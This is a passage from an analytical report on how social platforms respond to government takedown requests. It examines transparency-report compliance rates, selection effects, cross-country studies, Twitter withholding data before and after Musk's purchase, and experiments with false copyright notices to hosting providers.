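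One bulk request can largely determine a country's compliance rate by item while barely affecting its rate by request. If a government sends 99 requests that name one post each and one that names 901 posts, and the platform refuses only the large request, it has complied with 99% of the requests but 9.9% of the items. Indian requests to Google named 16 items each on average, and the South Korean requests to Tumblr named 146 sites each.

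Meta publishes neither rate. It counts the pieces of content it restricted because of local law, but not the requests it refused. The count excludes everything Meta removed under its own rules, which for Tumblr would be nearly all removals. It also includes restrictions that followed reports from companies and members of the public, so the total doesn't reflect government requests alone. When Meta restricts one post in several countries, it counts each country separately.

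Meta restricted more than 27 million items on Facebook and Instagram in the second half of 2025, down from more than 35 million in the first half, according to its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). Meta attributed the fall to a "slight reduction" in automated geoblocking in Indonesia. If a slight change in one country can move the worldwide total by about eight million, the total mostly reflects automated blocking that Indonesian law requires, and is weak evidence of how Meta's lawyers respond to government requests.

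Meta's figures offer a possible sign that reputational pressure affects compliance. When Meta restricts content because of a government or court request, it usually tells users which authority sent the request. It does not do so in Mexico, Costa Rica, Colombia, Argentina, Brazil, Hong Kong or India, mainly because of legal obligations and "regulatory considerations". Meta's restrictions in India rose steeply between 2025 and 2026, which is consistent with companies complying more often when users can't find out who made the request. But automated blocking could account for the whole increase, and the two explanations can't be separated without a count of refused requests.

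### Contacts that the reports miss

Much of the communication between governments and platforms happens outside official requests. Meta and TikTok give staff at NASK, a Polish state research institute, special reporting tools, and Google accepts their reports by email through a Polish contact. X assigned NASK two contacts and added a third before Poland's 2025 presidential election to deal with election disinformation. LinkedIn, Discord and Telegram offer no contact person, so NASK uses the same forms as everyone else.

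It is hard to know how the companies count such reports. Google says it counts government requests to check content against its own policies, so NASK's emails may be in its totals. On X, NASK's staff first report a post as ordinary users and then alert their contact, so X could easily record the report as a user complaint. When Meta removes a post under its own rules after NASK reports it, the post doesn't appear in Meta's figures on content restricted under local law.

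Figures from Malaysia suggest how large the gap between government and company counts could be. According to JURIST's *Malaysia urges TikTok and Meta to monitor harmful social media content* (2024), the country's communications regulator counted 42,904 cases of harmful online content in 2023 and required platforms to act in 51,638 cases in the first three months of 2024. For 2023, TikTok reported 2,202 Malaysian requests and Meta reported 8,600 restrictions, according to The Vibes. For the first half of 2024, TikTok reported 8,836 items and 2,822 accounts.

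Some of the difference arises because the counts use different units, and some because the regulator also deals with other platforms. Removals under Meta's own rules must account for much of the rest. But nobody outside these organisations can reconcile the numbers, and if informal messages make up even a modest share of the remainder, the published rates cover only the more formal part of the relationship.

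A count of zero requests can also mislead. Governments of 89 countries sent TikTok removal requests in the first half of 2025. Malaysia sent the most, 5,141, and Romania, which had annulled a presidential election in December 2024 amid concern about foreign influence on TikTok, sent about 3,432. China probably has more leverage than any other government over TikTok's Chinese parent company, ByteDance. Oluka (2026), in *Every Hour in the First Half of 2025, Roughly 1,700 Videos*, notes that China sent no requests and argues that Beijing doesn't need a formal request process. A simpler explanation is that TikTok doesn't operate in mainland China, where ByteDance runs a separate app.

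### What auditors and journalists found

Companies mostly began publishing these reports voluntarily, and they chose what to include. Urman and Makhortykh found that only Google identified the state body behind each request, and that no company reported whether the government had complained of a breach of the platform's rules, local law or both. Outsiders can therefore sometimes see a company's grounds for acting, but not the government's grounds for its request. Reddit separated rules-based from legal removals only in its worldwide totals. Urman and Makhortykh had to leave out Telegram and the Chinese networks WeChat, QQ and Weibo because they published no reports.

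Earlier research suggests that transparency reports serve more than one audience. A high compliance rate can embarrass a company in front of its users but reassure a government that the company cooperates. Pressure from both gives a company some reason to shape its numbers, and it has no obvious reason to make them comparable with a competitor's.

The EU has tried to fix this by imposing a common format. Since July 2025 the largest platforms have had to fill in standard templates, which include the number of orders they receive from national authorities. The Danish centre found that the new reports were still full of unclear and incomparable data. Eight social networks filed around 240 million moderation decisions under "other", including 91% of Snapchat's decisions and 70% of Facebook's. Snapchat had also been reporting about 50,000 notices a month about the sexual exploitation and abuse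 of minors, but reported only about 100 after the format changed. The drop presumably reflects a change in how Snapchat classified the notices rather than a fall in abuse.

Companies sometimes stop updating a published figure. In *Google’s Frozen DMCA Report Misses 3.4 Billion URLs, Raw Data Shows*, Van der Sar noted in December 2026 that the copyright page of Google's transparency report had shown the same total, 17.9 billion web addresses, since early May, while the raw data behind it had grown by another 3.4 billion. Copyright notices come mostly from private companies, so the fault doesn't affect the Indian figures, but it was found only when a journalist compared the page with the raw files.

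The most thorough audit so far, *Disarranged Harmonization*, compares platforms' transparency reports with a public EU database, where platforms must submit an entry for every moderation decision that affects a user. It covers the second half of 2025, when eight networks submitted 630 million entries, and found faults at all eight. X reported 388,095 actions that followed notices of illegal content, but the database contained no matching entries. Snapchat reported 2,961 such actions, while the database contained about 1.76 million. YouTube reported 84 actions prompted by trusted flaggers, but the database contained only one.

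These comparisons cover notices from users and flaggers. The study didn't test the figures on government orders, but they appear in the same set of reports, and there is no particular reason to expect them to be more accurate. The mismatches could come from errors, different readings of the law or separate teams counting in different ways. The researchers couldn't tell which of two conflicting numbers was right, and they couldn't detect a removal that a platform had left out of both.

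## Statistical comparisons across countries

Political scientists have used company transparency reports to study why some governments send more removal requests than others, and why platforms comply more with some governments than with others. Most researchers have studied the first question, but only research on the second directly tests legal specificity, legal reach and reputational pressure as explanations, because all three are meant to explain the company's behavior.

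### Which governments send requests

*Google Politics* (Meserve and Pemstein, 2017) compares democracies using Google's counts of censorship requests. Democracies sent more requests when they faced internal dissent and when their economies produced a lot of intellectual property. Those with proportional electoral systems sent fewer. Meserve and Pemstein attribute this to how much influence democratic institutions give narrow interests compared with diffuse ones. A film studio, for example, gains a lot from a removal, while each web user loses very little.

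The study explains the requests governments sent, not how Google answered them, but it suggests that democracies ask for different things. A country whose requests mostly concern pirated films would probably get a high compliance rate from Google regardless of its courts or politics.

Bambauer and Bambauer (2013), in *Vanished*, also studied requests sent, using Google's data for 2010 to 2012. They controlled for internet penetration and Google's market share in each country, since a government has little reason to send requests to Google if few people there use it. With these controls, the United States still produced more demands over alleged defamation than most other countries, despite its reputation for protecting speech.

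*Removing Incivility from Google* (2019) covers requests sent in 2017. In democracies, the main predictors of the number of requests were protecting vulnerable groups and maintaining social stability, while the rule of law had no influence. In non-democracies, no country characteristic predicted the number of requests, perhaps only because there were too few non-democracies to detect a pattern. In *Analyse von Anfragen aus autoritären Regimen zu Inhaltsbeschränkungen in sozialen Medien*, a working paper from the German think tank SWP, Majewski (2022) counted 28 autocracies and 60 democracies that sent requests to YouTube between 2014 and 2020.

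Another approach is to compare requests with the scores from 0 to 100 that Freedom House, a US organisation, gives countries for political rights and civil liberties. Google received 40,370 government requests about YouTube, web search and Blogger in 2020, and countries with lower scores tended to send more of them. But the correlation is only −0.14, so the score accounts for less than 2% of the variation. Russia sent 29,712 of the requests, and the other 85 countries sent 10,658 between them. South Korea, which scored 83, came second with 1,827, while Iraq, which scored 17, sent two.

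The correlation is stronger for requests that cite criticism of the government (−0.52), but that figure is based on only 23 entries in Google's data. For defamation, the correlation is too weak to distinguish from chance. None of these figures measures how Google responded.

Majewski's comparison shows how much the answer depends on the platform. It counts a country as democratic if it held free and fair elections followed by a peaceful transfer of power.

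| Platform, 2014–2020 | What the figures count | Autocracies | Democracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook and Instagram | 301,080 restricted items | 11% | 89% |
| Twitter | 181,114 requests | 47% | 53% |
| YouTube | 97,056 requests | 85% | 15% |

Democracies account for most of the censorship in Facebook's data, while non-democracies account for most of it in YouTube's. A few countries and incidents produce much of the difference. Russia sent 77% of the YouTube requests, and Japan sent more than half of the democracies' requests to Twitter. On Facebook, French authorities reported one image from the November 2015 terrorist attacks in Paris, and Meta restricted 32,100 copies of it. An Indian court order about a drinks manufacturer led to 16,600 restrictions, and a video of a school shooting in Mexico led to 2,133. Those three cases make up about a fifth of the democracies' total on Facebook.

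Low request counts can also be misleading. China sent Google only 172 requests in 2020, fewer than the United States, probably because it blocks Google's services and has little need to ask. A single regression could lead researchers to misread this low number as restraint. Flonk's *Social Unrest or Political Constraints?* proposes a two-stage model of requests to Google, which can treat whether a country sends any requests separately from how many it sends.

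### Do elections restrain governments?

*Democracy and Internet Control* (Meher and Zhang, 2023) offers a theory of why democracies might send fewer requests. In its model, a politician in office either decides personally whether to remove some content or leaves the decision to users. Some politicians are fair and want to remove only harmful content, while others are biased and want to remove everything. Voters can't see which type they have elected, so they judge by what the politician does.

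Suppose half of all politicians are fair and half of all content is harmful. If politicians decide what to remove, a fair one removes half of the content and a biased one removes all of it. When voters see a politician remove something, the chance that this politician is fair falls from one half to one third. They then prefer the challenger, who still has an even chance of being fair. A biased politician who wants to be re-elected therefore leaves removal to the users.

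This doesn't necessarily mean less content disappears. Meher and Zhang assume that the expected harm is serious enough for users to remove anything they can't judge. With the same numbers, autocracies and democracies both remove three quarters of content. Autocracies remove harmless material because biased rulers want it gone, and democracies remove it because politicians don't want to overrule badly informed voters.

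The theory concerns politicians' reputations, but when reputational pressure is a reason for compliance, it falls on the company. The model doesn't include a platform, so any decision to remove content succeeds. It can help explain which requests governments send, but not which ones platforms obey.

Meher and Zhang tested the theory on Google's data by relating the number of requests a government sent in a year to the share of the leader's term remaining. They controlled for national wealth, internet use, urbanisation, fixed differences between countries and changes common to all countries in a given year. They treated election timing as a natural experiment because most elections follow a set calendar. They concluded that requests from democratic governments fell significantly as elections approached.

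The estimates don't support that conclusion as it stands. Autocracies sent about 1,460 more requests a year at the end of a term than at the start. Adding the second coefficient, −1,482, gives the figure for democracies, a fall of about 22 requests over a whole term, which is close to zero. By the other measure, the number of years until the next election, democracies sent about 13 more requests for each year closer to the vote. Democracies sent fewer requests before elections only relative to autocracies, whose requests increased.

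The autocracies' increase may come from very few countries, since it is only about five times the 283 requests that the average country sent Google in 2018. Russia is the most likely source. Majewski reports that Russian requests to YouTube citing national security peaked at more than 14,500 in 2017, the year before a presidential election, and that autocracies' requests fell by more than 10,000 in 2019, mainly because of Russia. One Russian election cycle could therefore account for much of the pattern.

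Meher and Zhang's measure of government requests, Google's category "Government Officials", is also a problem. Google now uses that label for requests that officials make on their own behalf, and it lists police and communications regulators separately. Majewski notes that this finer breakdown exists only from 2019. Unless Meher and Zhang adjusted for the change, their total for a government could have dropped that year without any change in that government's behaviour.

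Court orders showed no significant election effect in either type of country. Meher and Zhang take this as a sign that judges are insulated from politics, which is plausible. But they also use court orders to measure decisions left to users, so the result does not support the theory's implication that such decisions become more common before elections.

### Which governments platforms obey

Pashakhin's comparison of Google, Meta and Twitter, one of the few to look at compliance, found that platforms complied less with requests from countries that were becoming more autocratic than with requests from democracies. Bruns, who summarised the talk, found the distinction between autocracies and autocratising countries unclear and advised treating transparency reports with caution. The distinction affects the result. In Majewski's data, Turkey is a democracy until 2015 and an autocracy from 2016,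 so a study that groups countries by how their regimes changed would put the same Turkish requests in a different group from a study that groups them by their regime at a given moment.

Meta publishes compliance figures only for requests for user data. If Pashakhin's compliance rates include Meta's figures, they may describe police requests for information about users, which raise different legal questions from takedown requests.

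Meher and Zhang report almost identical compliance rates on Twitter: 38.5% for autocracies and 38.7% for democracies, across 272,597 requests from 91 countries. This is a simple average, with no controls, and it conceals large differences between countries. Majewski gives Twitter's rates for 2020:

| Country | Majewski's classification | Requests Twitter complied with |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Democracy | 50% |
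| Turkey | Autocracy | 37% |
| Japan | Democracy | 31% |
| Russia | Autocracy | 24% |
| India | Democracy | 12% |

Neither regime type nor population predicts how the five countries rank by compliance rate. India, by far the most populous, had the lowest rate. The subject of the requests may matter more. South Korea's requests mostly concerned drugs and sexual offences, and Japan's concerned drugs, obscenity and moneylending. Twitter published no information about the subject of India's requests.

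Compliance rates also change too quickly for a country's political system to explain them. Majewski cites a finding that Twitter complied with 46% of Russian requests in the second half of 2018, more than for any other country. By 2020 the rate had roughly halved, while the number of Russian requests kept rising. By the first half of 2024, under Musk, the rates for Japan and Turkey had both risen a lot and their order had reversed, though X may also have changed how it counts.

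If platforms respond to legal specificity, they should comply with courts more often than with other state bodies. *The changing role of nation states in online content governance* tests something close to this with Google's data for 2009 to 2021. Google used to comply more with courts than with government agencies, but since 2016 it has complied with both at similar rates. Agencies may have learned to write better requests, Google may have become more willing to give in to them, or the mix of countries may have changed. Autocracies have sent YouTube far more requests than democracies since 2016, mostly from Russia, so the worldwide rate for agencies may now largely reflect how Google treats Russian agencies.

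Yu, Shen and Chen (2019), in *Governance on Social Media Data*, came closest to separating the number of requests from the platform's response to them. They ran one regression on how many requests 105 countries sent Facebook in 2017, adjusted for population, and another on how often Facebook replied. Countries with a weaker rule of law sent more requests, but neither the rule of law nor GDP per capita had a significant effect on the reply rate. Facebook replied more often to countries with more human freedom and to those with less political stability. These requests were all for user data, so the study can only suggest what a similar analysis of removal requests might find.

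### How governments' choices distort compliance rates

Even a perfect count of compliance wouldn't show whether a platform treats two governments differently, because governments choose which requests to send. Suppose a platform complies with 90% of strong requests and 20% of weak ones in every country. Officials in two countries each find 100 posts that clearly break the law and 900 that merely annoy them. Country A sends only the 100 strong cases, while Country B sends all 1,000. The platform would comply with 90% of Country A's requests and 27% of Country B's, even though it applies the same policy to both.

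| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Strong requests sent | 100 | 100 |
| Weak requests sent | 0 | 900 |
| Posts removed | 90 | 90 + 180 = 270 |
| Compliance rate | 90% | 27% |

Country A's higher compliance rate makes the platform appear to favour it, although the platform treats both countries identically and removes three times as many posts for country B. This selection effect can also hide real favouritism. If fear led the platform to comply with 30% of B's weak requests, B's compliance rate would rise only to 36%, still far below A's.

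Pashakhin's result therefore has at least two explanations. Platforms may resist autocratising governments, or those governments may send more weak requests. The equal rates on Twitter are just as ambiguous, because if autocracies' requests were weaker on average, an equal rate would mean Twitter deferred to them more.

The selection effect also makes it hard to measure the effect of a new law. Suppose country A makes local employees personally liable for the company's refusals, and the platform responds by complying with 40% of weak requests instead of 20%. Officials notice and start sending all 900 weak requests along with the 100 strong ones they already sent. The platform removes 450 of the 1,000 posts, so its compliance rate falls from 90% to 45% even though it is now twice as willing to remove lawful posts. A researcher who looked only at the rate would conclude that the law had failed.

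### What the comparisons can say about each explanation

The studies reach conflicting findings on how the rule of law relates to the requests governments send, and they provide little evidence on how it relates to compliance. A national rule-of-law score is also a poor measure of how legally specific requests are, because the same country produces both detailed court judgments and vague police notices. It would be better to compare police requests about defamation, such as those from India, with court orders about defamation from the same country and half-year, though the court cases would still tend to be stronger.

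Researchers have hardly tested whether market size affects compliance. GDP per capita measures how rich a country's people are, not how much money a company makes there, so a small rich country can score higher than a huge poor one. Yu and colleagues wanted to include Facebook's market share but dropped it because figures existed for only 41 of their countries. Bambauer and Bambauer did control for Google's market share, but in an analysis of the demands governments sent, not of Google's compliance. A proper test would compare each platform's revenue or number of users in each country with its response to similar requests.

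There is reasonable evidence that regime type affects what governments ask platforms to remove, particularly criticism of the government, but no good evidence that platforms favour either democracies or autocracies when the content of the request is the same.

The most useful data would be the requests, with the content, the legal basis and the company's decision. Researchers could grade the strength of each request without knowing which government sent it, then compare how platforms answered equally strong requests from different countries. Posts reported by several governments would be especially useful, because only the law and the sender would differ. If a platform hid the same video in a large market but not in a small one with an equivalent law, legal reach would be a much better explanation than legal specificity.

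## Records of blocked posts collected outside the companies

Outsiders can see some individual blocking decisions without relying on company totals. X labels the posts and accounts it withholds, and a public archive called Lumen holds copies of legal demands that companies have chosen to share. Most research on these records concerns Twitter, now X, and the records contain much more information about what the company blocked than about what it refused to block.

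### Labels and copies of demands

The label on a withheld post or account shows which country it is hidden in. In March 2025, X blocked the accounts of several student and left-wing groups in Turkey during protests over the detention of Istanbul's mayor. Bianet reported that users in Turkey saw the accounts marked "withheld in Turkey in response to a legal demand", while people abroad could still read them. According to X's *About country withheld content*, this wording means that X received a valid legal demand, such as a court order. A label that mentions "local law(s)" means that X withheld the content after a report through its support channels.

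X infers a user's country partly from account settings. Paroma Soni, who studied Indian takedowns for the Columbia Journalism Review in 2021, changed her country setting to the United States and could then read most of the tweets that Twitter had hidden in India. Researchers could find withheld tweets in bulk because Twitter's data feed listed the countries where each one was hidden.

Harvard's Berkman Klein Center runs the Lumen database, which held about 43 million notices by mid-2025, according to Bellingcat's *Lumen*. *Who Watches the Watchmen* (2019) found that 98.6% of Lumen's notices concerned copyright and only 0.15% were government requests.

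Companies decide what to share with Lumen. Google sends copies of demands whether or not it acts on them, so Lumen warns that a demand to Google in the archive doesn't prove that Google removed anything. Meta sends some government and court orders with a summary of its response. YouTube, Reddit and Automattic currently send nothing, and Twitter stopped on 15 April 2023.

Lumen probably lacks most of the demands that Twitter refused. Its manager, Adam Holland, said Twitter seemed to have sent "a copy of everything", as quoted in Techdirt's *Twitter Abruptly Stops Reporting On Gov’t Requests*. But X's *Removal Requests* (2022) describes publishing copies of the demands that had led it to withhold content, and Soni's data fit that narrower description. She found only about an eighth of India's takedown notices in the archive, at a time when Twitter complied with about a tenth of India's demands.

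### What Twitter withheld

For *A Dataset of State-Censored Tweets* (2020), Elmas, Overdorf and Aberer searched a 1% sample of all tweets from September 2011 to June 2020. They found 583,437 withheld tweets by 155,715 users, and 378,286 of these were retweets. Turkey, Germany, France, India and Russia accounted for 98% of the total.

The sample didn't show whether Twitter had withheld an entire account, so Elmas and colleagues looked for withheld retweets of tweets that were still visible. Some of the original tweets were harmless posts by Twitter's founder, which no government was likely to have complained about, so Twitter had probably withheld everything the retweeting account posted. The researchers combined this method with a search of users' social connections and an earlier BuzzFeed list, and identified 4,301 wholly withheld accounts.

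The sample recorded tweets as people posted them. If Twitter withheld a tweet a week later, the sample would show this only if somebody retweeted it afterwards. The dataset therefore probably over-represents wholly withheld accounts and widely shared posts.

The subjects differed by country. The number of newly withheld users in Turkey peaked while the Turkish army was capturing the Syrian city of Afrin from a Kurdish militia. The peak in Russia coincided with prosecutions of members of Hizb ut-Tahrir, an Islamist group that Russia classes as terrorist. Popular hashtags among accounts withheld in India concerned Kashmir. In Germany and France the accounts mostly appeared to promote far-right views, and around a tenth of them were less than a month old when Twitter first withheld the account or any of its posts. These differences support the suspicion that countries' compliance rates are not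 comparable, because governments request the removal of different kinds of content.

Most of the withheld users appeared to live outside the country that had blocked them. *An Analysis of Twitter Discourse on the War Between Russia and Ukraine* (2023) found something similar in a different sample, where 10.6% of the tweets withheld in Russia came from Ukraine. Governments often need a platform's help to silence critics abroad because they can't easily arrest them.

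Soni recovered the text of about 500 tweets named in Indian demands. Most were opinions on the news, jokes or messages of support for activists, and many concerned Kashmir's loss of autonomy, a citizenship law that discriminated against Muslims, or farmers' protests. Several notices called tweets "objectionable" or "seditious" without explaining why. Twitter evidently obeyed some demands that gave very poor legal reasons, though it rejected most of India's demands.

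### How much withholding Twitter disclosed

Rima Tanash and colleagues at Rice University compared Twitter's published totals of withheld tweets with their own count. For *The Decline of Social Media Censorship and the Rise of Self-Censorship*, they collected about 8.5 million tweets from Turkey in the 75 days after the failed coup of July 2016 and checked which ones Twitter marked as withheld there. Even without counting accounts withheld in full, they found 142,492 withheld tweets, or 6,402 after removing duplicate retweets. Twitter's report for that half-year disclosed 489.

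Their 2015 study had also found about ten times as much withholding as Twitter reported, and they advised other researchers not to rely on Twitter's figures. But some of the gap may come from timing. A retweet posted in August 2016 could repeat a tweet that Twitter had withheld two years earlier and presumably counted in an earlier report. Twitter's data don't include the date of withholding, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the thirteenfold difference timing explains.

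Before the coup, the most common subjects of withheld tweets were Kurdish issues and government corruption. Afterwards, the Gülen movement, which the government blamed for the coup, became another target. There were 72% fewer withheld tweets than in a sample from the June 2015 election, even though the later collection lasted three times as long.

About 41% of the users in the later sample had deleted their accounts, deleted tweets or made their accounts private, so this fall doesn't show that Turkey had become more tolerant or that Twitter was refusing more requests. Arrests over social media posts can reduce the number of withheld tweets by frightening people into silence.

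### What withholding does to an account

Withholding can take away most of an account's growth, even though it is meant to be a narrower measure than worldwide removal. Çetinkaya and Elmas (2025), in *State & Geopolitical Censorship on Twitter (X)*, compared 197 withheld accounts with 197 accounts that had similar numbers of followers and no withheld tweets. They treated an account as blocked from the date of its first withheld tweet that was followed only by withheld tweets. The table gives the accounts' daily averages for the 30 days before and after that date.

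| Daily measure | Withheld accounts, before | Withheld accounts, after | Comparison accounts, before | Comparison accounts, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New followers | 140 | 15 | 65 | 56 |
| Retweets received | 24 | 18 | 40 | 40 |
| Likes received | 20 | 15 | 44 | 50 |
| Tweets posted | 86 | 54 | 62 | 56 |

Follower growth for the withheld accounts fell by about 90%, and likes and retweets fell by 25%. The drop in follower growth is the more convincing result. Growth in the comparison group also slowed, by 14% over 30 days and 34% over 150 days, but growth for the withheld accounts slowed far more in every period.

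The 25% fall in engagement is harder to interpret because Çetinkaya and Elmas measured retweets and likes per day, not per tweet. Withheld accounts also posted 37% less in the first 30 days, which could explain the whole fall even if each tweet reached as many people as before. They describe the effect on posting as small, but they report a drop of at least a quarter for every period up to 90 days.

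From the start, the withheld accounts were also gaining followers more than twice as fast as the other group, perhaps because they were posting about a war or a protest. Some of that growth would have faded even if they had not been withheld. Matching accounts by their growth as well as their size would give a better estimate.

The effect of withholding an account also depends on where its audience is. The study covered 38 Russian state-linked accounts, including Russia Today and Sputnik, that Twitter withheld across the EU and the UK in 2022. It found no statistically significant effect for the group as a whole. Accounts with mainly European audiences usually grew more slowly afterwards, while some with audiences elsewhere kept growing. Sputnik Serbia still gained followers, though more slowly than before. But Russia Today's Arabic account, which had an audience outside Europe, went from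 gaining followers to losing them.

### Predicting which accounts Twitter withholds

Çetinkaya and Elmas also trained a model to predict which accounts Twitter had withheld. They gave it up to 50 tweets from each of 2,227 withheld accounts and 3,156 other accounts. The other accounts had all retweeted a withheld account, so the model couldn't succeed just by distinguishing topics such as politics and sport.

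Given one withheld account and one that was not withheld, the best version would rank the withheld one higher about 83% of the time (an AUC of 0.83). Its F1 score, which combines the share of its positive predictions that were right with the share of withheld accounts it found, was 0.73, compared with about 0.59 for labelling every account as withheld. A version that used only the text of the tweets reached an AUC of 0.82, and adding follower counts, likes and profile descriptions barely improved it.

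The paper concludes that censorship decisions are largely predictable. But an account is withheld only if a government asks and Twitter agrees, and the model can't separate the government's decision from Twitter's. Governments may never have complained about most of the comparison accounts. The result is therefore mainly evidence that governments choose targets by what people write, and it reveals little about how Twitter chose among the requests. A better test would use accounts that governments reported and Twitter left alone, which Lumen mostly lacks.

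### Twitter before and after its sale

Elon Musk completed his purchase of Twitter on 27 October 2022. The sale allows an unusual comparison of the same platform under different owners. Rest of World, a technology news outlet, analysed the government demands that Twitter had sent to Lumen, including some for users' data. The Washington Times (2023) gives the figures for the six months before the sale and the six months after it.

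| Outcome | Six months before the sale | After the sale, to mid-April 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Met in full | 280 (51%) | 808 (83%) |
| Met in part | 241 (44%) | 154 (16%) |
| Refused, or no outcome recorded | 26 (5%) | 9 (1%) |
| Total | 547 | 971 |

The Washington Times describes all 26 demands in the earlier period as denied, but The Wire quotes Rest of World's count of three refusals. The other 23 probably had no recorded outcome. Al Jazeera's *Twitter fulfilling more government censorship requests under Musk* reports that Twitter fully met 50% of demands and partly met 42% in the year before the sale, so the earlier period doesn't seem to have been unusual.

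Much of the coverage stressed that Twitter had recorded no refusals under Musk. This is the weakest part of the comparison, because the archive contained almost no refusals before the sale either. Lumen's records show that the old Twitter at least partly met 95% of demands, but the company itself reported acting on only 51% of the 47,572 legal demands it received in the second half of 2021. The archive also covers a tiny share of all demands. Twitter received about 53,000 removal requests in a later six-month reporting period (Nairametrics, 2023).

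The rise in full compliance from 51% to 83% is better evidence of a change. Twitter apparently became less likely to remove only some of the items in a demand. Several things other than Musk's preferences could explain this.

Turkey's share of the demands grew from 27% in the year before the sale to about half afterwards. Germany, which had not been among the top three, sent 26%. If Twitter had always fully met every German demand and half of all others, the new mix of requests would have raised the overall rate to about 63%, well short of 83%.

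Even if Twitter fully met every demand from other countries after the sale, it must have fully met at least 328 of Turkey's 491, or two-thirds. The mix of countries can explain the entire rise only if Twitter had also fully met at least two-thirds of the archive's Turkish demands from before the sale. Researchers could check this by counting the earlier notices.

Turkey passed a law against what it calls disinformation in 2022, at almost the same time as Twitter's sale. The law could have led Turkey to make more demands and made them more dangerous to refuse, whoever owned Twitter. It can't explain any change in how Twitter treated Germany, whose law on online hate speech had been in force since 2018. Google's responses to Turkey over the same months would help separate the effects of the law and the sale, because the law should have affected Google too.

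Musk cut Twitter's workforce by about 80%, to around 1,500, and closed its human rights team. Coda Story's *From Turkey to India, Twitter offers censorship on demand* attributes much of the change to the loss of policy staff who had checked whether demands were legitimate. This fits the fall in partial compliance, because someone has to judge each item before a company can obey only part of a demand, which takes much more work than removing everything.

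But a deliberate decision to obey more often would look the same in the data. Musk told the BBC in April 2023 that "we can't go beyond the laws of a country" and that Twitter would comply if its employees might otherwise go to prison. Private complainants with weak legal claims should also have succeeded more often after the cuts if staff shortages were the main cause, but not if the cause was fear of governments.

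Twitter's submissions to Lumen stopped in mid-April 2023, so the second period lasted about five and a half months. This makes the growth in demands look smaller than it was but doesn't affect the percentages. A bigger concern is that Twitter recorded the outcomes itself, through a largely automatic process. If the people who entered partial outcomes had left, some demands might have been recorded as fully met by default. There is no direct evidence that this happened, and Lumen has no later records for comparison.

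X's own reports, which don't depend on Lumen, also suggest that compliance rose. Twitter complied with 37% of Turkish requests in 2020, according to Majewski's working paper, and X complied with about 86% in the second half of 2024, according to Human Rights Watch's *Social Media Companies Should Resist Turkish State Censorship* (2025). Twitter probably became more compliant after the sale, at least towards Turkey, but the Lumen figures can't show how much of the change Musk caused.

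### What these records miss

The biggest gap in these records is refusals, because a post that a platform declines to block looks like any other post. According to Human Rights Watch, Meta disclosed in March 2025 that it had received Turkish court orders over the protests and had not acted on the protest-related requests. Outsiders know about these refusals only because Meta announced them. By contrast, the Turkish monitoring project EngelliWeb could count at least 471 accounts blocked on X between 19 March and 12 April.

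Worldwide removals are also missing from the datasets of withheld tweets. Between 2012 and July 2020, Twitter withheld 3,215 accounts in particular countries and removed 97,987 entirely after legal requests, according to figures that Elmas and colleagues cite. Twitter probably made many of those removals because the accounts broke its own rules. In the second half of 2021, it acted against 43,366 accounts that South Korean agencies had reported, for breaches of its rules on spam, illegal goods and child sexual exploitation.

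But worldwide removal can also affect political speech. In April 2023 the Indian journalist Saurav Das found that Twitter had removed tweets about India's home minister worldwide, Index on Censorship reported. A researcher who looked only for country labels would have missed these removals.

Even when a block is labeled, the demand behind it may be secret. Verfassungsblog's *Blocked Without Explanation* (2026) describes Indian users whom X told only that legal restrictions prevented it from giving more information. Volunteers can still count such cases. A list by the researcher Prateek Waghre had reached 316 Indian accounts when Millat Times reported on it in *Several X accounts critical of Modi govt withheld in India*. But the list can't show whether the orders were precise or lawful.

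Informal contacts leave even less evidence. Twitter's count of legal demands excluded requests in which officials asked it only to check content against its own rules, and a phone call to a policy manager produces no document for Lumen. X can also show a post to fewer people without hiding it. According to Сизов (2026), in *X повідомлятиме користувачів, коли уряди змушують його обмежувати їхні публікації*, X promised in September 2026 to tell users when it had done this to comply with local law. Posts limited in this way carry no withheld label, so datasets of withheld tweets would not include them.

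## Experiments with test notices

Archives of blocked posts contain few refusals and can't show what a platform would have done with a stronger or weaker request about the same post. Researchers can find out by sending notices themselves. They post content whose legal status they know, complain about it, and record what the company does and how long it takes. These tests are the only evidence on removals in which researchers deliberately vary the request. Because they choose both the content and the wording, they avoid the selection effect that distorts comparisons between governments.

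Some of these tests send companies false complaints about lawful content to see whether they remove too much, while others report abusive content to see whether they remove too little. In every test described here, the sender posed as a private person or organisation, not as a government.

### False complaints about lawful texts

In 2003 three Oxford researchers put part of John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* on two websites, one with a major British internet provider and one with a major American one. Mill published the book in 1859, so its copyright expired long ago. The researchers complained to both companies from a free Hotmail address, on behalf of an invented John Stuart Mill Heritage Foundation. The British provider removed the page within 24 hours, according to *The Multatuli Project* (Nas, 2004). The American provider sent back detailed questions, one of the researchers recalled in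 *How Liberty was lost on the internet* (Ahlert, 2004).

The American company wanted the complainant to use the wording that US copyright law prescribes, including a statement "under penalty of perjury", according to a summary in the research database Copyright Evidence, *Ahlert, Marsden and Yung (N.D.)*. The researchers stopped there, so nobody knows whether the company would have removed the page after receiving the statement. Nas suspects that it might have, because nothing suggested that its staff had looked at the page. The formalities protected Mill's text by making a false complaint riskier to send, but they did not make the provider check the complaint. Because the experiment tested only one provider per country, the difference may come from the companies rather than the legal systems.

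Nas's organisation, the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom, ran a larger test in 2004. It put an 1871 text by the Dutch writer Multatuli on websites hosted by ten internet providers. The first line gave the date, and a line at the end stated that the work was in the public domain. A few weeks later, the group began sending complaints from a Hotmail address in the name of Mr Droogleever, an invented legal adviser acting for an invented society that supposedly owned the copyright. He gave the exact address of the page and warned that under European law the provider was liable if it didn't act immediately.

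Seven of the ten providers removed the text. The fastest, Yourhosting, took less than three hours and told Droogleever that it normally required written proof but had made an exception. Another, iFast, sent him the customer's telephone number and year of birth, which he hadn't asked for. It removed the page after he threatened legal action.

Planet Internet and Demon had a formal procedure, with a questionnaire that asked complainants to identify themselves and supply evidence. Droogleever returned the questionnaire with a fake address, the telephone number of Rotterdam City Hall and no new argument. Both companies then gave the customer 48 hours to remove the page.

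Three of the ten providers left the text up. Freeler never dealt with the complaint, and UPC doubted the sender because of the Hotmail address. Only XS4ALL showed any sign of having read the page and rejected the complaint because it was wrong. Its lawyer told Droogleever when the author had died. XS4ALL had unusual experience with such claims because of a long legal fight with the Church of Scientology over material on its customers' websites, during which it designed the original questionnaire.

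Droogleever's notice was false, but it was specific in almost every respect, identifying the content, the supposed owner and the law. From these details the providers knew what to delete and were reminded that they could be liable, and most of them checked nothing else. This weakens the idea that precise requests succeed because they are legally sound.

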